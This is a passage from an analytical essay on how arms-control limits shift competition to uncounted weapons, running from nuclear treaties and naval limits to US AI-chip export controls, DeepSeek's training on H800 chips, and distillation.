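Russia now has about 60 heavy bombers. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that these could carry more than 650 nuclear weapons and that about 586 exist for them, of which roughly 200 are at bomber bases and the rest in central storage. Each treaty would have counted the same force differently:

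| Treaty | Rule for a Russian bomber with cruise missiles | Count for 60 bombers |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Not counted | 0 |
| SALT II | One delivery vehicle | 60 vehicles |
| START I | Eight warheads | 480 warheads |
| New START | One warhead | 60 warheads |

New START therefore left about 526 of the 586 weapons uncounted, while the START I rule would have left out only 106. New START counted warheads on missiles more accurately than START I did, but its count of bomber weapons was much less accurate.

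This gave Russia ample room to shift into weapons the treaty did not fully count. In September 2022 it declared 1,549 warheads on 540 delivery vehicles, which was one below the warhead limit and 160 below the vehicle limit. It could have taken 100 warheads off its missiles and added 100 bombers with twelve cruise missiles each. Because each bomber counted as one warhead, the treaty total would have stayed the same while the actual force grew by 1,100 weapons.

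The favourable counting rule was not enough to make Russia build more bombers, which are expensive and slow to produce. Russia plans as many as 50 new Tu-160s, but its forces had received only two of the four due in 2025 by early January 2026, and Ukrainian drones destroyed seven older bombers in June 2025. The gap also appears to have shrunk since the Federation of American Scientists put it at about 860 weapons in 2010, though the methods may differ.

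### What moved outside the limits

The evidence for redirection is better in the 1970s and 1980s. The Pentagon asked Congress for money for a long-range naval cruise missile in 1972, within weeks of the signing of SALT I, which did not cover such weapons. A protocol to SALT II would have banned deploying long-range cruise missiles on land and at sea, but only through 1981, and it allowed testing. The United States deployed them on land in 1983 and at sea in 1984. The limits made cruise missiles more attractive, but the missiles had also recently become practical because of better guidance and small jet engines.

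The Soviet Union had its own weapon outside the limits. The SS-20 was a mobile missile with three warheads and a range just under the 5,500 kilometres at which SALT II's limits began. It shared components with the SS-16, an ICBM that SALT II banned because the two would have been hard to tell apart in satellite images. The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20 in 1976, three years before that ban, so SALT II cannot have caused the deployment, though earlier limits on longer-range missiles may have encouraged it.

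The two governments closed much of this gap in 1987 with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of developing a prohibited cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied this. If the accusation was true, Russia violated the treaty rather than shifting to weapons it didn't cover.

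New START did not limit warheads in storage. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that the United States has about 3,700 warheads, about 1,770 of them deployed. They estimate that Russia has about 4,400, of which 1,796 are deployed, 810 are long-range warheads in storage and 1,794 are for shorter-range, "nonstrategic" weapons.

Many of the stored long-range warheads are left over from reductions. They make the reductions easier to reverse, but they do not show that either country moved its effort into stored weapons. Kristensen and colleagues think Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent. It could arm bombers within hours or days, but fully loading the submarines could take months and changing the ICBMs could take several years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the negotiators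 tried to prevent a rapid expansion by limiting launchers that were not in service.

Russia has also developed two types of long-range weapon that New START did not count. Burevestnik is a ground-launched, nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo. Burevestnik has had nearly a dozen failed tests, and Poseidon was not believed to be operational in March 2026. Russia plans three or possibly four submarines for Poseidon, two of which can reportedly carry up to six torpedoes each. If the others carry the same number, the submarines will hold at most 24 torpedoes in total, a small number compared with Russia's arsenal of 4,400 warheads.

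American missile defence explains these weapons better than the limit on warheads does. Russian leaders have long feared that the United States could one day intercept a retaliatory strike, and a torpedo or a low-flying cruise missile avoids defences built against ballistic missiles. Russia would have had that motive to build them even without New START, and the end of the ABM Treaty strengthened it.

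### Whether the treaties reduced the arsenals

Much of the reduction came from the end of the Cold War. According to US government figures, the American stockpile fell from about 22,200 warheads in 1989 to about 11,000 in 1994, and START I took effect only in December 1994. Many of the weapons removed were short-range ones that START did not count. Bush and Gorbachev had announced in 1991 that they would withdraw these weapons, in parallel statements without a treaty.

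Russian forces followed a similar course. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Reassert Russian Might, Sort Of*, by about 2006 Russia had roughly 3,500 operational long-range warheads, far below the 6,000 that START I allowed. It had also cut its operational nonstrategic weapons, which the treaty did not count, by more than half, to about 2,300. Those uncounted weapons should have increased if treaty limits had been driving the reductions and competition had been moving elsewhere. SALT II also suggests that treaty limits did not drive warhead numbers, since both sides observed its limits on MIRVed missiles in the early 1980s and their warheads still increased.

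The treaties mattered more once relations worsened. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, yet in September 2022 it declared a warhead total just under the limit. Being that close to the limit during a war, Russia would probably have exceeded it if the treaty had allowed it. Kristensen and colleagues also believe that Russia has put fewer warheads on its missiles than they can hold, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they partly assumed that Russia kept to the treaty.

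The danger also fell by Kissinger's measure. Russia has an estimated 892 warheads on its ICBMs, or 2.2 for each of the about 400 American ICBMs, compared with 4.7 under SALT II. Warheads have become more accurate since then, so the ratio overstates the improvement. But both sides also have far fewer weapons to use if deterrence fails, and the stored warheads and new Russian systems do not cancel that gain.

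The negotiators seem to have known about most of the gaps. They postponed a decision on cruise missiles in SALT II, chose the bomber discount in START I and knowingly accepted a less accurate count of bombers in New START.

### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its main limits for another year. The United States later rejected the offer, and one of its officials called the treaty a "bad deal". *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang 2026) reports that the American undersecretary of state Thomas DiNanno complained that the treaty left out Russia's tactical (nonstrategic) weapons. He asked for an agreement that covers all Russian nuclear weapons and addresses China's growing arsenal. Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

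Critics are right that New START did not count tactical weapons, but this does not show that the treaty pushed Russia into building more of them. American estimates of Russia's stockpile have fallen from 2,000–4,000 about fifteen years ago to 1,000–2,000, and the large increase that American commanders predicted in 2020 has not happened. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reported in September that the Pentagon is now interested in tactical weapons too. No treaty now limits American long-range weapons, so this interest is not a case of treaty limits redirecting competition.

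China has never accepted a limit on its long-range nuclear weapons, so a treaty between two other countries can count every warhead they own without covering China's growing stockpile. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites Pentagon estimates that this stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020, to just over 600 warheads, and will reach 1,000 by 2030.

In late September the Kremlin said that talks with the United States should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no limits and, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), no timetable. But Xi left out China's usual condition that the other two must first make deep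 cuts, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

New START's expiry will eventually help show how much the treaty restrained the United States and Russia. Knox (2026) warned in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* that their deployed forces could double within a few years. The first ten months without it are a poor test, because Russia has promised to keep the limits for now and would need years to put more warheads on its ICBMs. An increase would also be harder to detect, since Russia has published no figures for its forces since September 2022.

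## Why limits on one weapon shift effort to others

After 1922, Japan built heavy cruisers to replace the battleships it could no longer have. But the United States had chosen multiple-warhead missiles years before SALT I froze the number of its launchers. A good theory of how limits redirect effort has to explain why they seem to redirect a lot of it in some cases and very little in others.

### Buying weapons or inventing them

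In 1981 the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator published a formal model of how arms treaties affect military spending. In the model, defence agencies divide their money between buying existing weapons and researching new ones. A treaty limits the existing weapons but not the research, so agencies can spend the money they save on developing new weapons. Two theorems give the conditions under which a treaty leads to more innovation and to higher military spending. Brito and Intriligator concluded that treaties like SALT would generally speed up the race to build better weapons. They said that spending might also rise and that both countries might end up less secure.

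An example much simpler than their model shows why such conditions matter. Suppose a country's strength equals its spending on weapons multiplied by its spending on research, because research improves every weapon. With a budget of 100, it does best by spending 50 on each. A treaty then caps its weapons spending at 25.

| | Weapons | Research | Total spending | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the treaty | 50 | 50 | 100 | 2,500 |
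| Legislature takes back the savings | 25 | 50 | 75 | 1,250 |
| Agency keeps its whole budget | 25 | 75 | 100 | 1,875 |
| Government insists on its old strength | 25 | 100 | 125 | 2,500 |

Research rises if the agency keeps any of the savings. Total spending rises only if the government refuses to become much weaker. With a cap of c on weapons and a required strength of S, it has to spend S/c on research, so its total is:

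T = c + S/c

For a strength of 2,500, a cap of 40 raises the total cost only slightly, to 102.5, but a cap of 10 raises it to 260. A government that wants to keep its old strength can't save money under a cap, because it was already using the cheapest mix of weapons.

But a treaty limits the rival too, so a government may not need its old strength. If both legislatures take back the savings, each country spends 75 and the balance between them stays the same. Neither country can be sure, though, that the other has cut its spending. A country that cuts its budget to 75 while its rival keeps spending 100 has a strength of 1,250 against the rival's 1,875.

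Research could also fall under the cap, because each extra unit of research improves half as many weapons and so adds half as much strength. An agency has a much better reason to do more research if that research might produce a weapon the treaty doesn't limit.

The model fits the main historical cases only partly. After 1922 American naval spending stayed low for years, so Congress evidently took back much of the money. The navies mostly built more cruisers, a type they already had, so they shifted money between purchases rather than from purchases to research. The SALT I freeze saved the United States no money because it had no launcher programme to cut, so that case also fits less well than it first appears to.

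The model also depends on how much freedom agencies have. Gray observed in 1974 that the Pentagon's agencies were really competing with each other and with the budget office, and that the Soviet Union served partly to justify this contest. But he suspected that scholars had exaggerated how freely agencies could compete in this way, and doubted that a theory based on Washington would work equally well in other capitals. Mackay (1981), in *Concluding Remarks*, a published comment on the model, called it "ambitious and provocative" and said that economists still had no satisfactory account of how the executive, the legislature and the bureaucracy interact.

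Brito and Intriligator's later work leaves more room for treaties to help. In *Increasing returns to scale and the arms race* (1999), they considered weapons that rely heavily on electronics and software, where each additional unit can cost less than the one before. They found that an arms race in such weapons can settle at more than one stable level, and that both countries are better off at a lower one. An agreement that brought both down to the lower level might then last, since neither would gain from a small buildup.

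### New weapons in exchange for votes

A president who wants a treaty approved needs support from people who distrust it, and can offer to fund new weapons in return. This bargain could increase weapons spending even if the treaty saved no money.

The record of SALT I contains unusually direct evidence of such a bargain. Gray quotes "assurances" from the Senate hearings on the agreement, including one for "aggressive improvements and modernization programs" that would "maximize strategic capabilities" within the limits, and another for vigorous research and development. *The SALT Process* (1979), an essay by a member of the Senate's intelligence committee, describes how Defence Secretary Melvin Laird pressed Congress for weapons that the agreement allowed, such as the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Nixon agreed with Laird and said Brezhnev had made clear that the Soviet Union was going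 ahead with its own programmes wherever the agreement set no limit.

Nixon's administration also wanted new weapons as "bargaining chips" for the next round of talks, according to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*. The administration asked for $1.3 billion to keep speeding up work on Trident. In 1979, after signing SALT II, President Carter told Congress that one of the treaty's main advantages was that it let the United States go ahead with the MX missile. He planned to deploy 200 of them, with ten warheads each.

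These promises don't prove that the treaties caused the weapons. The Pentagon had begun work on both Trident and the B-1 before SALT I. Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977, though Reagan later revived it. The air force deployed only 50 MX missiles. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) notes that the Senate made its approval of New START conditional on a promise to rebuild the American nuclear force, but complains that the United States often failed to modernise the weapons it kept after earlier treaties. If so, Congress funded less of the shift to other weapons than presidents had promised.

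### How much a wider limit adds

In *Mechanics of some limited disarmament measures*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, Ferguson (1961) used simple economics to find that an agreement achieves more when it covers more kinds of weapon. To see why, suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 100 units of money to spend, and that each unit buys 10 units of strength if spent on weapon A, 8 if spent on weapon B and 5 if spent on weapon C.

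| Weapons banned | What the country buys | Strength | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 1,000 | 0 |
| B | A | 1,000 | 0 |
| A | B | 800 | 200 |
| A and B | C | 500 | 500 |

A ban on A alone reduces the country's strength by a fifth, even though the country redirects its entire budget. A ban on B alone does nothing, because nobody was buying B. But once A is banned, also banning B reduces the country's strength by another 300. Ferguson similarly argued that banning an inefficient weapon that nobody uses can still be worth something.

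For example, the earlier limit made small aircraft carriers attractive, even though they were inferior, because it did not count them. The London treaty of 1930 closed off that option by counting them.

Ferguson also argued that a narrow agreement is worth more if it makes the next one easier. In the example, if a ban on A creates a 50% chance of a later ban on B, its expected effect rises from 200 to 350. He thought that under some conditions several narrow measures could reinforce one another and make secret weapons disproportionately hard to build. For instance, a ban on flight tests would make it riskier for a government to rely on missiles it had deployed secretly.

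Negotiators agreed on wider limits in both main cases, eight years later for cruisers and seven years later for the number of warheads on each missile. But a narrow limit can make the next one harder to agree on if it gives a government a reason to depend on the unregulated weapons, as SALT I may have done with multiple warheads.

### Schelling and Gray on what went wrong

Schelling's 1985 complaint that negotiators haggled over numbers came from a wider worry that arms control had lost sight of its purpose. According to Michael Krepon's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013), Schelling saw little reason, apart from saving money, to prefer fewer weapons. He wanted each side to have reliable retaliatory weapons that were "neither susceptible to preemption nor capable of preemption", meaning that they could survive a first strike but could not destroy the enemy's weapons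 in one.

By this standard, the launcher freeze limited the wrong thing. *The inherent propensity toward peace or war embodied in weaponry* (1990) formalizes Schelling's idea with models of war in which the characteristics of weapons can push adversaries towards war or peace, whatever their leaders want.

Schelling also thought that arms negotiations often seemed to drive the arms race. They could do so by turning a limit into a target. The Washington treaty's maximum size for a cruiser became the standard size, and during SALT each side worried about matching whatever the other was allowed. When Carter announced his plan for the MX, the Federation of American Scientists, which supported arms control, complained that SALT had "induced" the rush to match the Soviet Union in large land-based missiles. But American officials also feared for the safety of their existing silos, and would have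 done so without a treaty.

Schelling is more convincing on what negotiators should have limited than on why they didn't limit it. Satellite images can be used to count silos, but not to judge how accurate the missiles inside are. Cameron adds that governments had aims besides stability. The new weapons that reassured allies such as West Germany also gave them less reason to acquire their own nuclear weapons. Krepon largely agrees with Schelling, but blames the weapons laboratories, the military services and the missile manufacturers for the continued buildup. He also defends counting weapons, because the totals show whether countries are moving in a safer direction.

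Schelling was too pessimistic about the future of arms control. He considered the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty its last success, but two years after he wrote that, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty.

Colin Gray doubted that better negotiators would help. In 1974 he thought SALT I had already encouraged the race in technology, though he acknowledged that the data were still missing. The number of American warheads later grew more slowly, which gives his view little support. In *House of Cards* (1992) he went further, arguing that countries hostile enough to need arms control will not agree to anything important, while those friendly enough to agree don't need it. The foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) places Dodge's book in this tradition and argues that American idealism about treaties has repeatedly put the country at a disadvantage over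 the past century.

Gray's argument explains why so many treaties leave out the weapons that governments most want. It is too strong as a general rule, because hostile governments can both want to avoid a particular cost or danger. The Soviet Union and the United States were hostile when they agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

### Treaties that steer a rival

Schelling and Gray both treat redirection as a failure, but for governments that use treaties to steer a rivalry towards their own strengths, it is the purpose. Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, describes three ways in which American governments did this to the Soviet Union:

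- They slowed a race until they were better placed to run it, as with missile defence in 1972.
- They moved competition into areas that suited them. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles but left alone those on ships and aircraft, where the United States had advantages.
- They stopped the Soviet Union from answering better American weapons with larger numbers or bigger missiles.

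Missile defence is an example. *The Purposes of Arms Control* recounts that Laird and his deputy, David Packard, at first wanted to build defences at twelve sites. In August 1969 the vice-president had to break a tie in the Senate to get money approved for the first phase. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress wouldn't pay for the rest and began to favour a strict limit, which would hold the Soviet Union to roughly what Congress would allow the United States. When Congress later seemed willing to pay for four sites, the Pentagon asked for a treaty that gave the United States four and the Soviet Union one. The final treaty allowed two each and let both sides continue research, which Laird and Packard hoped would eventually produce a better American system.

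Maurer's strongest evidence is what officials said privately. Politicians have an obvious reason to tell sceptics that a treaty favours their own side, as Kissinger did when he defended SALT I before Congress. But he had written to Nixon in May 1969 that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Laird told Nixon privately that under SALT I the United States could "still keep ahead" by making its missiles more accurate.

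These documents show what American officials wanted, but the treaties did not always give it to them. The United States had chosen multiple warheads before SALT I, so the agreement protected that choice more than it shifted effort toward it. The American lead in missile warheads was also gone within a decade. The INF Treaty did not start the American move to cruise missiles at sea either, since the navy had already begun deploying them in 1984. The 1991 START treaty is a better example, because it required the Soviet Union to give up half its heavy missiles and required no similar cut from the United States.

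Maurer suggests several reasons why a rival would agree to limits that steer its effort, including deception, weakness at home and different guesses about the future. Each side may also gain something different. In 1922 Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet, and the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan stronger near home. In the START talks, both governments were trying to steer the competition. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), Soviet negotiators promoted their own idea of strategic stability to restrain Reagan's nuclear buildup.

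*Arms Control Among Rivals* (Maurer, 2021) recommends, based on this history, that the United States avoid limits on weapons where it has a decisive lead, seek equal limits where it can compete but not dominate, and concede an advantage in weapons it doesn't want. If every government followed this advice, treaties would systematically leave out the weapons that some government expected to win with. That predicts the gap for multiple warheads in SALT I quite well, but the cruiser gap in 1922 less well, because Hughes had wanted to include smaller ships and Britain and France refused.

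### Nuclear tests moved underground

The Limited Test Ban Treaty shows that a limit can achieve most of what the public wanted even if competition continues. On 5 August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, according to the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*. They could still test underground.

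The table adds up the three countries' explosions from the yearly figures in Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2016*. The first row includes the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

| | In the atmosphere or under water | Underground | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1963 | 457 | 136 | 31 |
| 1964–1992 | 0 | 1,199 | 41 |

The three countries exploded more bombs per year after the treaty than before it. The Soviet Union clearly changed its behaviour, going from only two underground tests in total before the treaty to nine in 1964 and fourteen in 1965. The United States had already largely moved underground, with 57 such tests in 1962, 43 in 1963 and 45 in 1964, so the treaty mostly made permanent a change that was under way.

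Moving nuclear tests underground greatly reduced radioactive fallout. According to the United Nations, a fully contained underground explosion releases negligible fallout compared with one in the atmosphere. However, the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* notes that many underground tests leaked radioactive material into the air and contaminated the soil.

France and China did not sign, and they carried out another 69 atmospheric tests between them, the last in 1980. Atomic Archive's *Total Nuclear Testing Yields* lists 10 megatons for all French atmospheric tests and 21.9 for all Chinese ones, where a megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT. Soviet atmospheric tests, which ended in 1962, totaled 247 megatons. France and China together therefore exploded at most about an eighth as much in the atmosphere after 1963 as the Soviet Union alone had before. This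 is only a rough guide to how much fallout continued, because fallout also depends on a bomb's design and how close to the ground it explodes.

Moving nuclear tests underground did so little damage because the harm depended on where the bombs exploded. An underground test avoided most of the fallout, even if the military learned just as much from it. SALT I was different because a warhead on a permitted missile could destroy the same target as one on a prohibited missile.

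The treaty did much less to slow the development of weapons. Governments tested increasingly sophisticated warheads underground, and the American government had expected to benefit. McNamara told the Senate that the United States was better at underground testing, and he privately assured the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that both countries should "continue to expand their forces". But the treaty was also meant to make it harder for countries without nuclear weapons to develop them. According to Cameron, Soviet and American leaders were thinking particularly of West Germany, which signed and never built a bomb. American security guarantees probably mattered more to that decision than the difficulty of testing underground.

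The governments had considered a ban on all tests, which would have achieved more, but they disagreed about inspections. According to an account published by the National Academies, the United States wanted seven or eight inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept two or three. The account suggests they might have settled on four or five, but Khrushchev did not want to discuss the matter at the time. It calls the failure a tragedy because underground testing was still allowed.

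Ferguson's hope that one narrow agreement would ease the next was slow to come true in this case. The 1963 treaty dealt with fallout, which probably weakened public pressure for a complete ban. A comprehensive treaty did not open for signature until 1996, and it had not entered into force by October 2025 because nine of the countries that must ratify it had not done so.

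## US chip export thresholds and the responses to them

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which AI chips companies may sell to China. No treaty limits these chips, and the results of the US controls are the closest thing to a real test of how the AI industry responds to a limit on hardware. Unlike a party to a treaty, China agreed to nothing, so its developers break no commitment when they find a way around the controls. American laboratories can still buy any chip. The controls also apply to each chip sold, whereas a compute cap would apply to each training run.

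### The two-part test of 2022

The controls began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, wanted to keep China from using advanced chips for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Exporters needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, for any chip that met both of these conditions:

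- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, counting traffic in both directions.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to at least 4,800.

A chip could reach 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Connection speed matters because a large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave them idle.

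The thresholds closely matched the specifications of an existing chip, NVIDIA's A100. The *A100 datasheet* lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which comes to 4,992 in the rule's units, and links that carry 600 gigabytes per second. The chip was 4 per cent over the performance threshold and exactly at the connection threshold.

### Chips designed to pass

Nvidia could sell a chip freely in China if it fell below either of the two thresholds, so it lowered the connection speed. Its A800 had links of 400 gigabytes per second, which Lenovo Press, the server maker's technical publisher, lists as the only difference from the A100. Nvidia told Reuters that production began in the third quarter of 2022, so the chip was ready at about the same time as the rule. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*, the company said that the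 A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit.

Nvidia did the same with its next chip, the H100. The Chinese version, the H800, had links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. It was also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but very little for AI.

Nvidia designed these chips to fit a limit on each chip, as navies had designed the treaty cruisers to fit a limit on each ship, and China could buy as many as Nvidia would sell. The limit's effect on design is much clearer for the chips, because navies had wanted big cruisers before 1922 but no customer had asked for an A100 with slower links.

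### A new counted unit in 2023

A year later BIS concluded that chips below its limits could be nearly as good for training AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) stopped counting connection speed, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes was the very measure Nvidia had designed around. BIS kept the performance measure, renamed it total processing performance, and added performance density, which is total performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. For data-centre chips going to China, the rule worked as follows:

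| Total performance | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice, which BIS could reject |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice, which BIS could reject |

BIS added density to the rule to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a chip of 800 square millimetres has a performance of 4,800, and its maker divides the design into three equal chips with a performance of 1,600 each. A limit on performance alone would not cover the smaller chips, but each still has a density of 6 and so needs a licence. A chip with a performance of 1,600 would have to be larger than 500 square millimetres to fall outside the rule entirely, which would make it more expensive to produce.

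A drawback of the wider unit was that, as CSET points out, it also covered powerful gaming chips and weaker data-centre chips, not just the chips developers need for the most advanced models.

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, for China. The table shows 16-bit performance without the shortcuts that some chips offer for data containing many zeros.

| Chip | Total performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence under 2022 rule | Licence under 2023 rule |
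|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | No | No |

The H20 was just under the 2,400 threshold, with a density of about 2.9. It had fast links, which BIS no longer counted, and its memory was faster than the H100's. BIS had never counted memory speed. The H20 was far weaker than the H800 for training but still good for inference, because memory speed often matters more than arithmetic when a model is producing text. This was redirection again, but with a much greater loss of performance. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 as well.

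In 2022, BIS deliberately allowed exports of weaker chips to avoid disrupting ordinary trade. Its explanation a year later suggests that it had underestimated how useful chips with slower links would be.

### How DeepSeek trained on the H800

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that performed about as well in DeepSeek's own tests as leading American models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or just under two months. The widely quoted cost of $5.576 million assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour and excludes earlier research and experiments.

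Much of the saving came from a design called mixture of experts. The model has 671 billion parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or piece of text. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If every parameter had worked on every token, the same run would have needed about 18 times as much.

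The drawback is that the "experts", the parts of the model that handle different tokens, sit on different chips, so data has to travel between them. At first this took about as long as the computing itself. A chip that computed and then waited for data would have been idle half the time. DeepSeek dealt with this in several ways:

- A scheduling method called DualPipe let each chip compute on one batch of data while it sent and received another, which hid nearly all the waiting.
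- The engineers sent each token to at most four servers. The data crossed the slow links between servers once, at 50 gigabytes per second, and then spread through the faster links inside each server, at 160. (The H800's advertised 400 is a maximum that counts both directions.)
- They used 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage this traffic.
- They saved enough memory to avoid splitting individual calculations across chips, a common technique that depends on fast links.

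DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory is twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. In trial runs on two smaller models, this changed the training error by less than 0.25 per cent.

### How much the controls contributed

The controls may have made DeepSeek efficient, and the best evidence for this is DeepSeek's own account. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) attributes the H800's slower links to "regulatory compliance" and lists DualPipe among the methods the engineers considered because of the chip's limitations.

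But the controls had not slowed the links between servers, which were the slowest in DeepSeek's system. Servers with unrestricted H100s commonly used links of the same speed. DualPipe and the four-server rule mostly deal with traffic between servers, so a lab with H100s would have had reason to use them too. DeepSeek also found that DualPipe saves time even when communication is not a heavy burden.

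Mixture of experts is even harder to explain as a response to slower links, because it requires more communication between chips. Google, which had plenty of its own chips, had published a large mixture-of-experts system, GShard, by 2021. The 8-bit method built on earlier work by Nvidia and others, though DeepSeek was the first to show that it worked for a model that large. American laboratories, which faced no limit on the chips they could buy, were also getting more capability from each FLOP in these years.

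The controls may also have made chips scarce, or made Chinese companies fear a shortage, which would give developers a reason to economise on everything, not only on communication. But any developer saves money by using fewer chips, with or without export controls. The controls therefore probably explain some of the engineering around the H800's links, but only a small part of V3's total saving.

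V3 is also a weak test of how developers respond to a compute shortage, because the H800 matched the H100's arithmetic speed for AI work. BIS had blocked new sales of the H800 a year before V3 appeared, but it could not take back chips already in China.

### Training on American models' answers

Chinese developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, such as answers to questions or demonstrations of tasks. Export controls on chips do not cover the purchase of these outputs.

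Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In a typical example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was getting repeated use from one expensive query.

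Distillation is legal and common outside China too, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing ones. DeepSeek distilled reasoning skills into V3 from another of its own models. But a distilled model can't do everything the original model can, and it still needs a lot of compute. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

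In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

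Both sides have an interest in their answer, and the documents show that distillation is widespread but don't show how much weaker Chinese models would be without it. A model that learned mainly from American ones would normally stay somewhat behind them, and Chinese models generally have, but a country with fewer good chips would probably be behind anyway. The controls make distillation more valuable by making compute harder to get, which is a plausible case of redirection, but developers would also use distillation because it's cheap.

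### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also rent restricted chips in another country's data centre and use them over the internet. BIS knew about this in 2023, when it extended the licence requirement to chips sold to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world and asked cloud providers for comments on possible further rules. But a Chinese company could still rent chips from a foreign owner. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced a bill to close the gap, told Congress that controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access.

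A BIS rule of 16 November 2026 requires data centres abroad that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get these licences (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

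Renting computing power was a form of redirection, but smuggling chips is closer to cheating because it breaks American law. Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart. For example, the Singapore-based company Megaspeed provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and the US Justice Department is investigating it over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

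### Chips and models in late 2026

While closing this gap, the United States has loosened its limits on direct sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, ended the default refusal of licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips. BIS now considers each application separately, subject to conditions. The H200 has about three times the performance of the A100, which BIS blocked in 2022. The most advanced American chips remain off limits.

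Chinese models are close behind American ones. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated from benchmark scores in early December that the best Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. This comparison doesn't show how much more Chinese developers would have achieved without the export controls. Benchmark scores also don't measure how many users a company has enough chips to serve.

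The controls may have reduced China's computing power without reducing AI capability worldwide by the same amount. DeepSeek published its methods, so an American laboratory can use them on faster chips, whereas a navy that built a better cruiser kept the ship for itself. American developers have also begun building products on Chinese models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). To the extent that the controls encouraged new methods, both countries benefited from those methods.

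## Caps on AI training compute and algorithmic efficiency

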